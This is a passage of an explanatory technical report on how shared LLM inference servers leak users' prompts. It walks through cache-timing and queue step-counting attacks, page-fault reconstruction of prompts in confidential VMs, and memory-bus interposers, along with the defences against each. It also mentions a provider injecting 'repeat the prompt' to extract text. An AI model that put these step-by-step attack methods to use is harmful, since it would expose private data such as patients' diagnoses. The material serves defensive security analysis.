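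The "yes" entries for a separate server mean that no other customer's text would be exposed, though the bugs would remain. A Cloudflare customer with their own server who sent an overlong prompt would still have received a wrong answer, perhaps containing text from a colleague's earlier request.

This matters when an organisation's staff should not all see the same data. The hospital could protect its prompts from a malicious image by moving the scan software to another machine, but its nurses and researchers would still share one inference server. A bug that mixed up their requests could show a researcher what a nurse had typed, whatever the form allowed. A second server for the researchers would prevent that, but it would need GPU memory for its own copy of the model.

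## Cache defences and the proven limits of hiding cache hits

An operator can stop users from testing guesses against each other's cached prompts by giving each user a separate cache. Separate caches lose the time saved when different users' prompts begin with the same text, so researchers have looked for ways to keep sharing. Some proposals share only harmless text, and others disguise cache hits. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that a hit also speeds up the requests waiting behind it, which lets an attacker get around most of these defences. They also proved a limit on how much users can gain from a shared cache without leakage.

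### Separate caches

The simplest way to separate users is to add a salt to the cache keys. In Addagada's proposal, called KVGov, the server uses a keyed hash function, HMAC, to derive each user's salt from a secret and the user's identity. It mixes the salt σ into the hash of the first block:

$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{secret},\ \text{user } p), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_p,\ t_0,\dots,t_{15})$$

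The hashes form a chain, so the salt changes every later hash too, and two nurses who enter the same diagnosis can never match each other's blocks. Deriving the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds. The form's software has to attach the salt, because a caller who could copy a colleague's salt would share that colleague's cache.

vLLM's developers added their salt option after the disclosure of a timing vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, according to *CacheSolidarity*. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested two ways to separate users on SGLang: a separate branch of the radix tree for each user, and salts in the form of extra cache keys. They ran three published attacks on three models. Without a defence, up to 92 per cent of attempts succeeded. With either kind of separation, at most 1 per cent did.

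The main drawback of separation is lost reuse. On a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, it raised the median TTFT by about 45 per cent. The slowdown would probably be smaller at the hospital. Each nurse's first request would have to process the guidelines again, which takes about 110 ms, but later requests could reuse that nurse's own copy. Thirty copies would take up 60,000 tokens of cache.

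Most of this cost would disappear if the salt started at the first private block, as Addagada proposes. If that is block k, then

$$h_k = H(\sigma_p,\ h_{k-1},\ \text{tokens of block } k)$$

and the other blocks follow the ordinary rule. For a prompt of 2,119 tokens, of which the first 2,000 are the same for everyone, the estimated TTFT is 41.2 ms. The measured times were 32.8 ms with full reuse and 149.6 ms with none, so this method would keep

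$$\frac{149.6 - 41.2}{149.6 - 32.8} \approx 93\%$$

of the benefit. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate falls to 63 per cent. Both figures are extrapolations, and probably slightly pessimistic ones. They charge 0.071 ms for each private token, while each reused token saved only 0.055 ms in the measurements. In the hospital's template, each request would have to process at most 43 tokens, or about 3 ms of work.

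Addagada tested KVGov's protection only in a simulation, in which every hit took 5 ms and every miss 50 ms. The attacks always succeeded without the salt and never with it, but the simulation's rules guaranteed both results. Better evidence for salts comes from the way the hashes work and from Yan and Zhang's tests on a real server. The simulation is more informative about clearing the cache after each session, which still let 10 to 20 per cent of attacks succeed.

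Salts cannot protect a semantic cache, because it matches requests by similarity instead of by hash. The operator has to keep a separate index of stored requests for each user.

### Sharing only some text

SafeKV keeps new blocks private until a detector, which combines fixed rules with a language model, classifies them as harmless. In Yan and Zhang's tests, SafeKV barely slowed requests for public text, but it was almost as slow as full separation when many users shared a sensitive text. Up to 2 per cent of attacks succeeded. They attribute these successes to private text that the detector had misclassified as public.

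CachePrune also shares only data that it classifies as non-sensitive. In its strictest setting, it shares fixed system prompts and retrieved documents. However, Sun and Xiao point out that a public document can reveal something private, because the user's question determines which document the server retrieves. If the hospital's system retrieved a leaflet about HIV, a cache hit on that leaflet would show that someone had asked about HIV.

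*CacheSolidarity* describes a system that restricts sharing based on who reuses cached blocks, not on what they contain. The server records which user created each block. When a second user's prompt matches some of these blocks, the server flags the last matching block. Other users can then reuse the text up to the flag, but beyond it they can reuse only blocks they created themselves. In its own evaluation, the system achieved up to 70 per cent more cache reuse and 30 per cent lower latency than separate caches.

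The paper acknowledges two gaps in the protection. It does not cover the first block of a prompt or stop an attacker who guesses a text correctly and is the first to reuse it. The hospital's template would mostly avoid both gaps. Once two nurses had entered different diagnoses, the server would flag the last block of the guidelines, and nobody could match another nurse's diagnosis. But if the diagnosis came at the top of the prompt, it would be in the unprotected first block.

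### Disguising a hit

Random delays are the simplest way to hide cache hits. In Addagada's simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms reduced the success rate of a PromptPeek-like attack to under 1 per cent. The noise had no effect on the simulated InputSnatch attack, because that attacker learned about hits directly instead of inferring them from response times.

Yan and Zhang designed Mirage to add delays only when someone seems to be guessing. It works as follows:

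1. The server keeps a score for each private prefix, such as the text before a form's field. The score rises with every new continuation that a user tries and gradually falls over time.
2. By default, the first continuation goes through at normal speed. A different one soon afterwards puts the prefix into lockdown.
3. During lockdown, the server holds back each answer until the time that a slow cache miss would have taken. It delays all the tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.
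4. If several guesses arrive together, the server releases their answers in random order, which hides the signal that PromptPeek uses.

The GPU does not wait during these delays. It moves straight on to other requests, so the provider keeps the benefit of the cache.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The first three numeric columns give the success rates of attacks modelled on those by Song and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the TTFT when 64 users shared one sensitive prefix on a nearly full server.

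| Defence | Guessing tokens by timing | Guessing fields by timing | Reading the order of answers | TTFT when busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% | 542 ms |
| Separate tree branches | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 1,858 ms |
| Cache salt | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 611 ms |

On a quieter server, a user who made a single request for sensitive text waited 150 ms with Mirage, about the same as with no defence. During an attack, the wait rose to 418 ms. Yan and Zhang also trained classifiers to tell delayed hits from real misses. The classifiers scored between 0.53 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, so a small signal remained.

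Mirage suits the hospital less well than these figures suggest. It is meant to stop attackers who need many guesses, but an attacker needs only one guess to check whether someone has just asked about a particular patient, and by default Mirage doesn't delay the first guess. The operator can set it to delay the first request too, but then every request for sensitive text takes about 417 ms.

A patient attacker could also wait for the score to fall between guesses. This attack succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time in an idealised test. Yan and Zhang consider that unrealistic, partly because the victim's text would have to stay in the cache for hours. The text probably wouldn't last that long on a busy commercial service, but it might on a quiet hospital server.

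They also adapted Mirage to semantic caches, where salts don't help. In a test covering only 40 medical topics, an attacker tried to detect whether anyone had asked about a given topic. Mirage reduced the attacker's accuracy from 99 per cent to between 47 and 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

### Reading a hit from the requests behind it

Most inference servers process a limited number of tokens in each step. When the start of a prompt is in the cache, the server skips it and has room for more of the next request. Sun and Xiao found that this moves every waiting request forward by the same amount. On an idle vLLM server, a 1,024-token cache hit made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 or 69 ms earlier.

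An attacker can therefore detect a hit without timing the guess itself. Suppose each step processes 2,048 tokens, the default on the L40S GPU in these tests, and the attacker wants to know whether a text of 256 tokens is in the cache. On an idle server, this takes four requests, each asking for one token of output:

1. The attacker sends 4,096 tokens of new random text, which keep the server busy for two steps.
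2. The attacker sends the probe, which contains the 256-token text and 48 new tokens.
3. The attacker sends two more requests made of new text, called listeners. The first has 2,000 tokens and the second has 2,048.

The server then fills its steps like this:

| Step | Text in the cache | Text not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Random text | Random text |
| 3 | 48 tokens of the probe and all of the first listener | 304 tokens of the probe and 1,744 of the first listener |
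| 4 | All of the second listener | Last 256 tokens of the first listener and 1,792 of the second |
| 5 | – | Last 256 tokens of the second listener |

If the text is in the cache, the first listener finishes in step 3, and its answer arrives about 153 ms after step 2 ends. If not, it finishes in step 4, and its answer arrives 304 to 309 ms after step 2 ends.

Sun and Xiao measure success as the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. The four-request attack scored 0.985 to 0.989, even when the cached text was a single 16-token block.

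On a busier server, where other people's requests take up part of each step, the attacker sends many short listeners before and after the probe in one burst. Listeners that finish in the same step get their answers together, which shows where each step ended. By comparing the steps before and after the probe, the attacker can tell whether the server had to process the text. One reading takes 20 to 176 requests, with more for shorter texts.

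To test this, Sun and Xiao replayed traffic recorded from a Microsoft Azure service. At up to half the server's capacity, a single probe had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. An earlier design did worse on 256-token texts, so they corrected it and repeated the experiment with every setting fixed in advance. The probe's own response time was a much weaker signal, with an advantage of at most 0.19 for the 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity.

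The attack depends on several conditions:

- The server has to take requests in order of arrival and process them in steps, as all ten programs that Sun and Xiao surveyed do by default.
- The victim's text must still be in the cache, and the server must not be short of memory. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had already discarded some of the victims' text.
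- Usually, no other request may arrive during the burst. For a text of 1,024 tokens at half load, the attacker had to send 51 requests within about 76 ms to have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding interruption.

Larger steps also make short texts harder to detect. On a GPU whose steps held 8,192 tokens, the advantage for a text of 1,024 tokens was at most 0.45. The attack tests only complete guesses, and Sun and Xiao did not use it to reconstruct prompts token by token.

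In the hospital's prompt, the right diagnosis adds only 32 matching tokens, too few for the tested version to detect during the day. At night, the four-request version might detect them. The attacker would have to be someone who writes their own prompts, such as a researcher, because a nurse using the form can't choose the listeners' length. The requests also have to wait in the queue together, so limiting each person to one request at a time should stop an attacker with only one account.

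### Defences that the attack defeats

Several earlier papers, including those by Gu, Li and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, suggested making a cache hit look like a miss. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version that removed every trace of the hit from the probe's own answer. The listeners still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang, because the server skipped the work on a hit.

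Random delays also failed. With KVGov's 20 ms of noise, the advantage stayed at or above 0.987 at up to half load. The noise is small compared with a full step of about 150 ms, and an attacker can average it over many listeners. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, or 9 to 16 times the shift that the listeners detect.

Selective sharing protects only the text that the server keeps private. In one test, the victim asked questions about a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the attacker tried to identify which of four passages the server had retrieved. The attacker knew when the victim asked and was right 85 to 97 per cent of the time. Sharing retrieved documents, as CachePrune does, would still allow this attack.

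Against CacheSolidarity, the attack had an advantage of about 0.98 in detecting the first reuse of a text by another user. The flags also leaked information, because a flag's position depends on how much of the victim's prompt matched earlier text, and reading them gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. *CacheSolidarity* also describes a component that turns the protection off when hits and misses have similar response times. That would be risky here, because the listeners can detect a hit even when the probe's own response time barely changes.

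Sun and Xiao tested other defences but not Mirage, and Yan and Zhang did not test Mirage against step counting. Mirage's guarantee does not cover that attack. It limits what an attacker can learn from the timing of the guess's own answer once the prefix is in lockdown, but it does not extend to requests with other prefixes waiting in the queue. Mirage keeps the GPU working at full speed, so those requests still move forward after a hit. The attacker also needs only one probe, which by default comes before any lockdown.

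Step counting would therefore probably work against Mirage when the attacker can send listeners with unrelated text. If everyone had to use the same template, the listeners would share its prefix and Mirage might delay them too, but it is unknown whether the delay would hide the steps.

### The limit on hiding hits

Sun and Xiao trace these failures to a common cause. If a shared cache makes the service faster for a user, that user can observe the improvement and learn something from it. They turn this into a theorem. Let ε be the largest advantage that any attacker can have, and let k be the number of other accounts that have sent or stored a particular text. Let R be the range of the benefit, for example the longest possible wait minus the shortest. Then a user's average gain from that text is limited by

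$$\text{gain} \le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

The proof compares the real service with one where the k accounts send random text instead of the shared text. It replaces the text one account at a time. Each replacement is the change an attacker tries to detect, so it can alter what the user observes by at most ε. After all k replacements, the total change is at most kε and the user gets no benefit from the shared text, so the original benefit can't have been larger than a change of kε allows.

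Suppose waits range from 0 to 150 ms and ε is 0.01. The average gain is at most 1.5 ms if one other person has sent the text, but if 100 people have, the limit is 150 ms, which is no restriction because waits never differ by more than that. The theorem is therefore most restrictive when few people share a text or when the operator allows no leakage (ε = 0). With no leakage, users gain nothing from text that other accounts have sent.

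The provider can still save energy by using the cache. Sun and Xiao describe a server that works out when each answer would be ready if there were no hits between users, then releases it at that time. It skips the cached work but leaves the GPU idle instead of starting the next request early. The server also has to add a small safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. On a server kept busy with prompts, the margins added over 0.4 to 50 seconds could equal the time saved by one 1,024-token hit.

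The theorem assumes that the time a step takes depends on the number and length of the requests, not on their words. This is roughly true of dense models, which use the whole network for every token, but not of mixture-of-experts models, so the proof does not cover those. The attack worked on one such model, with an advantage ranging from 0.948 to 1. The theorem also covers only users who stay within a rate limit and relies on assumptions about how the other accounts behave.

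The theorem assumes all shared text is secret, but a cache hit on the hospital's guidelines reveals only that someone has used the form. Applying the salt only from the diagnosis onward would therefore keep most of the caching speedup without revealing anything about patients.

### Salts and answers of fixed length

Sun and Xiao recommend salts for operators who need to keep users apart. They conclude that a separate salt for each account leaks nothing, provided that the victim's account meets three conditions:

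- The attacker does not use the same account. A form or relay that merges its users into one account breaks this condition.
- The length of the victim's answers is fixed. The model must generate the same number of tokens every time, even if it finishes its answer early.
- The victim's later requests do not depend on what the answers say. They may depend on when the answers arrive and how long they are.

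Answer length matters because a longer answer takes up capacity for more steps and slows down other users' requests. An attacker can measure this slowdown even when no prompts match in the cache. The hospital's free-text answers would not meet the condition, but a template that always returns a one-token code would. The operator could also make the model generate a fixed number of tokens and have the form's software remove the padding.

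The last condition is harder for the hospital to meet. If a serious diagnosis leads the nurse to send several follow-up questions, the extra traffic could reveal the diagnosis, no matter how long each answer is.

The finding also covers only prompts of equal length, so a salt does not hide differences in token count between diagnoses. The hospital would have to pad the field to a constant number of tokens. If it also used a separate salt for each nurse and fixed the length of answers, a dense model would leak very little through its cache or queue, as long as nurses did not base their next request on an earlier answer.

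### Tracking data on the GPU

Salts do not protect against software faults that mix up users' data, as happened at Cloudflare. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the danger in *Here is a GIFT* by exploiting a known flaw in an old version of vLLM. They changed the function that gives the GPU the location of each user's KV cache, then sent greetings from two users, Alice and Bob. Both users received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

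Their defence, GIFT, encrypts each user's text with a separate key. Only a small trusted program can decrypt the text and control the GPU. It records who owns each area of GPU memory and blocks any operation that would combine two users' data or read an area with no recorded owner. It also encrypts each answer with its owner's key, so a faulty server cannot give one user a readable copy of another's answer. An ownership check like this should have stopped Cloudflare's model from reading other customers' old data.

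GIFT reduced throughput by up to about 5 per cent. A version that also protects against the host's operator reduced it by up to 10.7 per cent when the server used speculative decoding. Developers must help write a rule for each type of GPU operation, and Shi and colleagues have done this for 29 types.

GIFT explicitly excludes side channels. Keeping Alice's data out of Bob's answers does not hide how long her request takes or how much it slows down his. An operator would therefore need both GIFT and the measures against timing attacks.

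## Confidential computing as a stronger boundary

Separate caches and ownership checks protect users from each other, but not from the host's operator, which is a cloud company if the hospital rents its server. Running the inference server in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an approach called confidential computing, prevents the host from reading the server's memory. The host can still observe which parts of that memory the server uses, and in 2026 researchers recovered whole prompts from these memory access patterns.

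### Encrypted memory and proof of what is running

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect selected parts of a program, while others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*). A protected virtual machine, or confidential VM, can hold a complete inference server. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host's software never has, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The same is true of an intruder who has escaped from a neighbouring container and taken over the host.

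Encryption alone doesn't tell the hospital which software is handling its prompts, or whether the machine has a TEE at all. It can check both through remote attestation. Li, Gim and Zhong (2024), in *Confidential Prompting*, describe a typical procedure for a server with a GPU:

1. The hospital inspects the source code of the VM's software, builds it and computes a hash of the result.
2. It sends the VM a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
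3. The VM obtains a token from NVIDIA's attestation service that confirms the state of the GPU.
4. The processor signs a report containing the random number, a hash of NVIDIA's token and a hash of the software that the VM loaded at startup.
5. The hospital checks the signature, compares the hashes and sends prompts only if everything matches.

A match proves which software started, but that software may still have bugs or a backdoor.

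NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works on the H100. The VM and the GPU agree on encryption keys, then exchange data through a buffer in ordinary memory, where the host sees only ciphertext. NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe inside, so the GPU leaves its own memory unencrypted and blocks outside access to a protected region that can cover about 90 per cent of it. The GPU wipes its memory before another VM can use it, but not between requests, so the server's prefix cache works as usual.

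With confidential computing, the hospital has to trust the makers of the processor and GPU and the software inside the VM, but no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or host software with its text. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid trusting the hardware too, but Forough and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 10,000 times the normal computation, which rules it out for a large interactive model.

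### What it costs

How much confidential mode slows inference depends heavily on the server's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. On one GPU with an unmodified version of SGLang, the loss was 35 to 39 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they explain the source of the difference.

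In confidential mode, the CPU sends commands to the GPU through an encrypted channel. This increased the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A simulated decode step with about 181 commands took 2.6 ms without confidential mode and 6.4 ms with it. When the CPU recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, called a CUDA graph, the step took 2.50 ms without confidential mode and 2.59 ms with it.

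Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger performance loss on a rented Google Cloud machine. With a fixed number of requests in progress, two models processed 11.5 to 20.2 per cent more requests without protection than with it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity.

They also report that TTFT rose by 21.8 per cent for one model and 27.8 per cent for the other. Most of the delay was time spent in a growing queue, because requests arrived at 10 and 5 per second, while the server completed at most about 1.5 and 1 per second in the other experiment. The increases are therefore a poor guide to performance on a normal day. A lightly used server like the hospital's should have enough spare capacity to absorb the ordinary overhead.

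Inference in a TEE is much slower without a GPU. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) gives a response time of 11.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model on a protected CPU, compared with 0.41 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode.

### Keeping prompts from the model's provider

An ordinary confidential VM hides prompts from the cloud provider but not from the company that supplies the inference server, because the server receives them in readable form. Li and colleagues designed Petridish to hide prompts from both companies by combining a confidential VM with restrictions on the programs inside it.

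Each user has a separate process in the VM, which handles prefill and keeps the prompt's keys and values. A service process shared by all users generates the answers. For each new token, the model has to combine information from the prompt with information from the answer so far, a calculation called attention. Petridish divides this calculation between the two processes. In each layer of the model, the service process sends a query to the user's process, which returns a result A_in for the prompt. The service process computes A_out for the answer so far and merges the two:

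$$A = \frac{\gamma_{in}\,A_{in} + \gamma_{out}\,A_{out}}{\gamma_{in}+\gamma_{out}}$$

The weights γ measure how strongly the query matches each part. The merged result is mathematically identical to the usual one, so the model's answers do not change.

A small trusted program, the Process Controller, relays all messages. It uses Linux namespaces, the same feature that separates containers, to cut the users' processes off from the network. This stops users from copying the model's parameters out of the VM. Everyone can inspect the trusted software and verify it through attestation, and nobody has administrator access.

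Petridish keeps each prompt's cache in its owner's process, so one user can't test guesses against another's cached prompt. Its protection against the provider is weaker. The service process has access to every answer, and the hospital's answers would probably include the diagnosis. Li and colleagues also assume that the provider follows the protocol. A dishonest provider could insert "repeat the prompt" into the answer and let the model continue from there, which Li and colleagues suggest detecting by monitoring shifts in the model's attention. They argue that the provider can't work back from A_in to the prompt because the calculation loses information, but they don't prove this.

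The main alternative to Petridish is to give each user a complete copy of the model. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 GB, so an 80 GB GPU has room for only three copies. Petridish needs one copy, and in tests its latency was about a fifth of that of separate copies. It was still much slower than a normal shared server, partly because data passing between processes went through the CPU and had to be encrypted each time. Turning off the GPU's confidential mode cut the total time by about two thirds.

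### Recovering text from memory accesses

The host of a confidential VM can't read the VM's memory but still manages it. The host can block a page (a 4 KiB section of memory) and receive an alert, called a page fault, when the VM next tries to use that page. If the pages a program uses depend on the text it is processing, these alerts can reveal the text.

Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used this method against servers that skip inactive parts of a model. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units called neurons, many of which may output zero for a given token. A server can save time by not reading the weights that would multiply those zeros. But the active neurons differ from token to token, and the weights for one neuron usually fill at least one page. The attack works as follows:

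1. The host supplies the VM's disk, so the attacker can watch the VM load the model file and learn which pages hold which neurons.
2. The attacker blocks the pages of up to 100 neurons in the first layer and records which ones the server uses for each token.
3. On another computer, the attacker runs a copy of the same model. It lists the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the attacker chooses the first one that activates the same neurons.

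Fifteen neurons can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, just enough for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary to have its own. In practice, some tokens share a pattern, so the attacker needs more neurons and the model's predictions to tell those tokens apart.

The researchers tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: OPT, ReluLLaMA, Nemotron-3, Llama 2 and Gemma. The models ran on PowerInfer, a server designed to skip inactive neurons, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. When the researchers monitored 100 neurons, the prompts and answers they reconstructed scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences in which 1 is a perfect match. This held for all five models on five collections of text, including medical and legal material. Monitoring the 100 neurons slowed the server by 3.7 to 7.2 per cent, which an operator might not notice. Monitoring every neuron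 in the first layer slowed it by 33 to 114 per cent.

The attacker controls the host's software and has a copy of the model's weights, but needs no physical access and never sends the server a prompt. The copy doesn't have to be exact. When the victim had privately fine-tuned the model with small add-on weights, the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four models using 200 neurons, and 0.91 on OPT using 400.

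The choice of server matters more. Llama 2 and Gemma don't naturally have many inactive neurons, so the researchers modified PowerInfer to ignore the weaker half of each model's neuron outputs. An ordinary server that uses every neuron would not reveal this pattern of inactivity. Running the whole model on a GPU would also prevent this attack, but moving only half the neurons there is an unreliable defence. With the most active half on the GPU, three models still scored 1, Nemotron scored 0.90 and OPT scored 0.03.

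Jo and colleagues discuss several other countermeasures:

- Turning off the skipping removes the signal but gives up a speed gain of as much as twofold.
- Shuffling the neurons in an encrypted model file hides their locations, although an attacker who can send prompts could learn them again.
- Moving data around continually, a technique called oblivious RAM, gives stronger protection at a higher cost.
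- Keeping the weights secret helps only if the attacker can't identify or copy the model.

The hospital's GPU server would probably avoid SparSEEty, but the TDXRay attack threatens it more directly. Even when the model runs on a GPU, the CPU usually converts the prompt into tokens, looking up table entries that depend on the text. TDXRay records these lookups by combining page faults with a processor-cache attack. The attacker controls the host and must first send some prompts of their own to find the tables in memory. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack then reconstructed prompts with over 90 per cent similarity to the originals. Most deployments of confidential VMs don't try to protect against such side channels, according to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026).

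A fixed template does not protect against either attack, because both reveal the diagnosis along with everything else. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says the software inside the TEE should prevent the leak by avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues also suggest a monitor inside the VM that looks for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses.

Lee and colleagues built OTRO, a remedy of the kind Intel recommends. It stores the tables in a secret random order and reshuffles them before the order of lookups can reveal anything. Earlier versions of this idea made the conversion into tokens 53 to 369 times slower. OTRO keeps several shuffled copies and rebuilds one while the others are in use, which is possible because the tables never change. It also lets the GPU start on the first part of a long prompt while the CPU is still converting the rest. For prompts of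 realistic length, three of the four models tested responded as quickly as they did without protection. The host can still see the prompt's length, so the hospital would also have to pad the diagnosis field.

### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker who can open the server can also place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory, as two groups of researchers did in 2025.

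In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 to build a device that records memory traffic. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By matching repeated ciphertexts, the researchers extracted a key that Intel's processors use for attestation. They could then sign reports claiming that any machine was a genuine TEE, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer while running the work without protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential VM. The attacker needs physical access and a modified operating system on the host.

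The other attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer that cost less than €50. The interposer alters signals on their way to memory so that the attacker can reach protected areas. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, which KU Leuven says broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV without leaving a trace. Maintenance staff at a data centre could have the necessary access.

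The manufacturers do not expect these products to prevent physical attacks. Intel (2025) declined to register Battering RAM as a vulnerability, though it recommends a memory-integrity mode on newer Xeon processors for some extra protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

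A valid report therefore does not rule out a dishonest operator who has tampered with the hardware or obtained a key. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. So the hospital still has to trust the cloud company's physical security.

### A TEE or a dedicated machine

A TEE is not designed to hide everything about the work inside it. The host provides the VM's network connection, so the operator can record the size and timing of encrypted packets. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* cautions that attestation identifies the software but does not limit what leaks through traffic or shared hardware. Users of the same protected server can still test guesses against its prefix cache unless the server separates users from one another.

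A TEE also cannot fix flaws in the software it protects. The NEAR AI intruder took control of a server running inside a TEE, and the models that Duddu and He tested in a TEE revealed private details in their answers.

An operator could instead give each customer a dedicated machine with its own inference server. The table compares this with a TEE on a machine and server that several customers share.

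| Threat | Shared server in a TEE | Dedicated machine without a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Host's administrator reads the memory | Prevented, barring side channels or physical attacks | Not prevented |
| Neighbouring program times shared hardware | Still possible | Prevented |
| Another customer tests guesses against the cache | Still possible without separate caches | Prevented |
| Server bug mixes up customers' text | Still possible | Prevented |
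| Observer records packet sizes and timing | Still possible | Still possible |
| Model reveals private text in its answer | Still possible | Still possible |

A TEE mainly protects against the operator by limiting what it can read, while a dedicated machine mainly protects against other customers by keeping them off the hardware. The cost of a dedicated machine depends on how busy it is, because nobody else can use the GPU when it is idle. A TEE adds a few per cent to the cost of a well-configured server, or perhaps a fifth to the cost of a less suitable one.

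A hospital that owns its server would gain more by moving the vendor's scan software to another machine than by adding a TEE, unless it distrusts its own administrators. If the hospital rents the server, the cloud company can read every prompt even on a dedicated machine, so the hospital would need a TEE as well.
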